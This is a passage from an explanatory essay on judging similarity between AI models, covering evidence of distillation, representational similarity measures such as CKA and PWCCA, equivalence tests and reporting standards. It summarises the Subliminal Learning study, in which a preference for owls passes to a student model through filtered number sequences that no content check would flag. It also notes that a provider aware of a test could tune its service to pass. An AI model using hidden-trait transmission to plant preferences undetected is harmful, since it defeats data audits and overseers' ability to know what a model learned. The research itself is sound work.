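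However, Phi-4 is a poor example of an independent model. Microsoft trained it largely on synthetic text, and its technical report calls GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, Phi-4's "teacher". If the classifiers found almost no trace of OpenAI's style in a model that had learned from GPT-4o, a low match can't show that a developer didn't use OpenAI's outputs. A high match could still be evidence that a developer used them, but judging the strength of that evidence would require many more models with known histories.

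Several model families share much of what makes text sound machine-written. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) describes a detector that uses samples of one model's writing to distinguish machine text from human text. Given samples from Mistral-Nemo, it scored 0.88 at recognising text by Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.92 when the samples came from Qwen3-14B itself. This suggests that two models may have similar styles without a specific connection. However, the test compared machine writing with human writing, so classifiers may still be able to tell models apart.

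Independent models often produce similar content too. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. If a rival's model also calls time a river, that is little evidence that it was copied.

R1 could also have picked up some of the style of OpenAI's models from the public web, without deliberate distillation. In material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not intentionally included synthetic data when it trained R1's base model, but acknowledged that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Comparing finished texts can't distinguish such accidental exposure from a secret programme of collecting answers through OpenAI's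 service, although most people would judge the two very differently.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transmit a trait that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the results so that only numbers remained, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

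The trait did not pass between GPT-4.1 nano and a Qwen model. A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' proof shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that a small change Δ then turns the original model into the teacher. For any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One small step of training the student to imitate the teacher changes its weights by

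ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the difference in their outputs is then no longer JΔ.

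A check on the meaning of the training data, or even a careful reader, would have found only numbers and nothing about owls. If a suspect model shares a strange preference with another model, and nothing in its training data explains it, the two may have started from the same weights. But if a rival distils a model into one with different starting weights, the new model probably won't acquire such preferences in this way, so their absence is no evidence that distillation didn't take place.

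### Access and independent creation

As in music, the strongest evidence of distillation may be evidence of access rather than similarity. A company that offers a model as a service can log who uses it and what they ask. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and data about the requests, but outsiders can't verify this without the logs.

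In September 2026, three US security agencies made a broader accusation, that companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had engaged in "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's report *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Sources disagree about how much the companies gained from it. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one of several factors.

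Account records are evidence of access and of what a company collected. They don't show how much of that data the company used to train a particular model, or how much worse the model would have been without it. Distillation is also not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

Access to open weights is weak evidence of copying, because anyone could have downloaded Qwen2.5-14B, just as almost anyone could have heard a hit song. The dispute depends mainly on whether the similarity could have arisen independently. Independent creation is hardly a credible defence when the weights match neuron by neuron. It is much more plausible when the models share only a similar style or an answer. An accuser would then need to show that unrelated models seldom have the same features, just as an accuser in a music case would need to show that the shared features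 are rare in earlier songs.

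## How can a representation be shown to fit the question?

The purpose of a comparison determines which differences it should detect. Researchers can then test whether a particular representation and similarity measure detect them.

In 2021 Ding and colleagues proposed such a test for measures of internal similarity. A measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (*sensitivity*) and not to changes that don't (*specificity*). In the same way, a good medical test comes out positive for people with the disease and negative for everyone else.

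### Which measures pass?

Ding and colleagues began with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. To test specificity, they compared copies trained from different random starting weights, expecting the same layer to be similar in each copy. PWCCA, a weighted version of CCA, gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two copies than between the seventh layer and any other layer in the same copy. The starting weights had less effect on CKA and Procrustes distance.

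To test sensitivity, researchers deleted the directions in which a layer's activations varied, starting with those in which they varied least. They measured the damage with a *probe*, a simple classifier that used the remaining activations to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. A distance measure counted as detecting the damage once it placed the original and reduced activations further apart than the activations of two copies of the model with different starting weights.

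| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (initially 80%, chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA misses so much because high-variance directions dominate it. Suppose a layer's activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 3 in another. Deleting the weaker direction removes 8% of the variance, but CKA between the old and new activations is still 0.996. If the probe relied on the weaker direction, its accuracy would fall to chance.

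Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a score. They took the most accurate of a varied set of networks and layers as a reference. They calculated how much each of the others differed from it in activations and in accuracy, and correlated the two sets of differences. When the networks differed in starting weights and deleted directions, the rank correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. When they differed in starting weights and layer, CKA had the highest correlation, closely followed by Procrustes.

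These scores also cast doubt on the original test of specificity. One hundred copies of BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, did about equally well on ordinary questions, but their accuracy on deliberately misleading ones ranged from 0 to almost 60%. Differences in the copies' activations on ordinary questions correlated with these differences in accuracy at 0.46 to 0.57, depending on the measure, and PWCCA had the highest correlation. Some of PWCCA's response to random seeds therefore reflected real differences in behaviour. In the hardest tests, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.25.

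### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 measures on 14 network designs and seven datasets. Three of the designs process language, seven process images and four process graphs, such as papers linked by citations.

The benchmark has two ways of determining which networks should count as similar. One, *grounding by prediction*, uses a set of networks, usually ten, that differ only in their random seed. Pairs with more similar activations should differ less in accuracy in the first test and in their individual predictions in the second.

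*Grounding by design* uses groups of networks trained differently, so that networks in the same group should be more alike than networks in different groups. The groups differ in how many training labels were random, how reliably an artificial clue indicated the label, or how heavily the training inputs were altered. A sixth test checks whether nearby layers of one network are more alike than distant ones.

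The next table gives the results for BERT on film reviews. In rows three to five, 1 means that the measure separated the groups perfectly. The other rows show correlations. The neighbour measure is closely related to nearest-neighbour overlap.

| Test | CKA | Shared neighbours | Procrustes | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy | −0.06 | 0.17 | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Differences in predictions | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
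| Random training labels | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Artificial clue | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Altered training inputs | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

No measure was best for every type of data. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs, while the neighbour measure ranked first for images. Small changes to a measure also affected its score. Procrustes distance scored 0.49 on BERT's random-label test, but a version that doesn't scale both sets of activations to the same overall size scored 0.86.

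The ranking of measures depends on the criterion. RSA did not stand out overall in *ReSi*, but it came first in *Measuring the Measures* (2025), which scored measures by how well they separated families of models.

*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) added measures based on *diffusion geometry*. These measures turn the similarities between inputs into the probabilities of a random walk from one input to another. Taking more steps reveals coarser groupings. The paper's main innovation is to let the walk alternate between layers, so that it goes from one input to another only if some third input is close to the first in one layer and to the second in the next. This produces one score for several layers together.

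On film reviews, one of these measures had a correlation of 0.74 with differences in the predictions of SmolLM2, a small language model, while the best of the 24 earlier measures reached 0.57. But on a second language dataset the new measure's correlation was −0.34, so it tended to rate networks as more alike when their predictions differed more. The best earlier measure reached 0.66 on that dataset.

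Khandait and Gerken also used different layers for different tests and called the layers they chose the most effective, which suggests that they compared results before choosing. Their results on Ding and colleagues' hardest language tests are more convincing, because there they used all eight layers. The best correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.41 on one test and from 0.12 to 0.20 on the other.

### Is this circular?

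Accuracy on film reviews is also a representation of behaviour, and it ignores everything else a network does. A critic could therefore say that these tests show only which measure agrees with the testers' preferred representation. Music researchers who used court verdicts as their standard had the same problem. *ReSi* can even penalise a measure for correctly detecting internal differences between networks, since those networks may make identical predictions.

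The best reply is that the criterion comes from the question, not from a theory of similarity. Someone who needs two networks to classify reviews alike has a reason to use agreement in classification as the criterion, whichever similarity measure does best by it. The result holds only for that purpose, which is enough because nobody needs a measure that suits every purpose.

Researchers might compare activations instead of testing the behaviour directly because, as Ding and colleagues argue, a few behavioural tests may miss important differences. In their experiment, activations on ordinary questions helped predict failures on misleading ones. Researchers can check a measure where they know the answer and then use it where they don't, but this can fail, as the drop from 0.74 to −0.34 shows.

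The reply is stronger if the criterion doesn't depend on the models. Khaous and Wisniewski measured the resonances of the vocal tract directly from recordings and used them to map each language's vowels. They fixed this map before using any model, so a claim about which model reproduces it better can be wrong, rather than just different from someone else's. The known doses of harmful advice in Kaplan's study served a similar purpose.

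An external reference can also contain errors. Maps from two halves of the recordings were almost identical, with a median reliability of 0.997, but a consistent software error would appear in both halves. The map also doesn't show that a good speech model *should* arrange vowels this way.

### How small a difference is small enough?

An *equivalence test* checks whether two models differ by less than a *margin*, the largest difference that would not matter, which the tester fixes before seeing the results. An ordinary test can't show that the models match, because it may find no difference simply for lack of data. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. One tries to rule out that the new model is better by the margin or more, and the other that it is worse by as much. Passing both at the 5% level is equivalent to the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lying within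 the margin in either direction.

Suppose a new version of a model scores 1 point higher than the old one, with a 95% interval from −2 to 4, and the margin is 3 points. The interval includes 0, so the test hasn't shown a difference. The 90% interval, which runs from about −1.5 to 3.5, includes differences above 3, so the test hasn't shown equivalence either. The tester needs more questions. If the observed gap stayed at 1 point as questions were added, the results would change as follows.

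| Number of questions | 95% interval | 90% interval | Shows a difference? | Shows equivalence within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | −2.0 to 4.0 | −1.5 to 3.5 | No | No |
| Twice as many | −1.1 to 3.1 | −0.8 to 2.8 | No | Yes |
| 16 times as many | 0.25 to 1.75 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |

Real results can resemble the last row. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did detectably better in one language than in the other, but by at most 4.8 points. The equivalence margin was 10 points, so these results counted as equivalent. A Korean school choosing a model might want a smaller margin.

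The tester should fix the margin first, because it can decide the verdict. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five of ten pairs of models were equivalent in prediction error at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were equivalent at 0.03. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set its margin at 5 points and used 3 and 7 points as checks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated margins from the data and explains that these can rule out larger differences but can't establish equivalence.

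The number of questions required depends on how many answers flip between right and wrong. On each question, one model's score minus the other's is 1, 0 or −1. Its square is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, so if the two kinds of flip balance, the variance equals the flip rate *f*. For a margin *m* and 80% power, the required number is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *f* / *m*², or about 8.6 *f* / *m*².

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the median flip rate was 14%, so showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 3,000 questions. (Singh gives 2,164, but that calculation uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which provides only about 60% power when the models are equally accurate.)

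Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original. None stated a margin in advance, and none included the individual answers an outsider would need to check the claim.

In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. If individual answers matter, the flip rate also needs a margin that allows for the flips an unchanged model produces.

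### One representation or several?

Several representations may suit the same question equally well. In a *multiverse analysis*, researchers list the defensible options for each choice, run the comparison under every combination and report all the results. Two sets of prompts, three rules for extracting answers and two ways of counting refusals would give 12 results.

Such choices can affect results more than a change of model. Singh applied two extraction rules to the same model replies to mathematical problems and got accuracies of 23.2% and 56.6%.

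Khaous and Wisniewski varied their choices one at a time and measured each effect as a percentage of the gap between an untrained network's score and a perfect score. On this scale, trained models scored 9.4 points higher than plain measurements of the sound.

| Choice | Change in the trained models' lead |
|---|---|
| Which 14 English vowels to include | 10.7 points |
| Whether to discard vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds | 8.6 points |
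| Whether to use 28 English vowel categories or 12 | 8.3 points |
| Which formula for distance to use | 7.2 points |
| Whether to use each model's best layer or a fixed depth | 4.9 points |
| Whether to average by mean or median | 0.8 points |

Only the vowels and the layer had effects clearly distinguishable from zero. Different sets of 14 vowels still put the 27 models and other systems in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but with sets of five vowels the correlation fell to 0.54. With enough vowels, the order of the models was therefore a safer conclusion than the size of the lead.

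The results of a multiverse analysis shouldn't be counted as votes, because they come from the same data and an analyst can tilt the count by including several near-copies of a favoured option. The options should also address the same question. In the earlier example about the capital of France, models P and Q were 0.4 apart by exact text and 0 apart by city. The average of 0.2 wouldn't help someone who cared about wording or someone who cared about the answer.

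Running several analyses and reporting only one is more dangerous. If two behaviours matched and 12 independent tests each had a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one test would show a difference 46% of the time. Someone who wanted to report a match could instead pick a representation that discards a real difference.

Picking each model's best layer inflates scores in the same way. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this choice accounted for 46% of the trained models' typical lead over plain measurements of the sound, which have only one layer. In a similar test on images, raw pixels scored higher than all three trained models when every model was compared at the same relative depth.

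Fixing one representation in advance removes this freedom and keeps the false-alarm rate at its stated level. It also helps in disputes, because the parties can agree on a representation before either knows which side it will favour. In the music cases, though, experts chose which notes to write down after learning which songs they had to compare.

A fixed choice of representation may still be a poor one, and a company that knows the test can adjust its service to pass. An auditor can reduce the second risk by giving the details only to a third party until the test is over. Even a written plan leaves room for interpretation. Singh's count of claims with too few test questions went from one to five, then to four and back to one as he revised his reading of his own rule about margins, though he disclosed every change.

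Khaous and Wisniewski discovered late that a group they had called self-supervised included two models trained with human supervision. They had already named the group's members in their plan, so they left the group unchanged and disclosed the problem.

For most decisions, it is best to choose one main representation and a few alternatives in advance. The main one determines the outcome, and the alternatives show how much that outcome depends on the choice of representation.

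### What a report should include

Suppose a customer claims that a hosted model is as good at school mathematics as it was in May. The table uses invented results to show what a reader would need to judge the claim.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Accuracy has not changed by 2 points or more. The claim does not cover wording or the model's origin |
| Models and settings | Host, model name, dates, temperature and instructions |
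| Inputs | All 3,000 questions, and the rule for leaving any out |
| Representation | The last number in each reply, with the extraction code. Refusals count as wrong |
| Similarity measure | Difference in the share of right answers, question by question |
| Null baseline | 9% of answers flipped between two runs in May |
| Margin | 2 points, with the reason and the date of the decision |
| Result | A fall of 0.4 points, with a 90% interval from −1.5 to 0.7. 14% of answers flipped |
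| Other analyses | Results under two other extraction rules |
| Raw data | Every reply from both dates |

A reader could accept the claim about accuracy and still suspect that the service had changed, because more answers flipped than in May. A report that gave only the two accuracy scores would not show how many answers flipped.

Comparisons of activations also require specifying the layers compared, any centring or scaling, and the exact version of each model. Khaous and Wisniewski did not record which versions they ran, and later could not tell which of two versions they had used for six of the 11 models they had downloaded from a public site.

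The raw replies are especially valuable because a reader with a different question can apply a different representation to them. Singh estimates that the individual results for a few thousand questions take up only a few megabytes. If the customer doesn't save the replies and the host withdraws the old version, nobody can collect them again.
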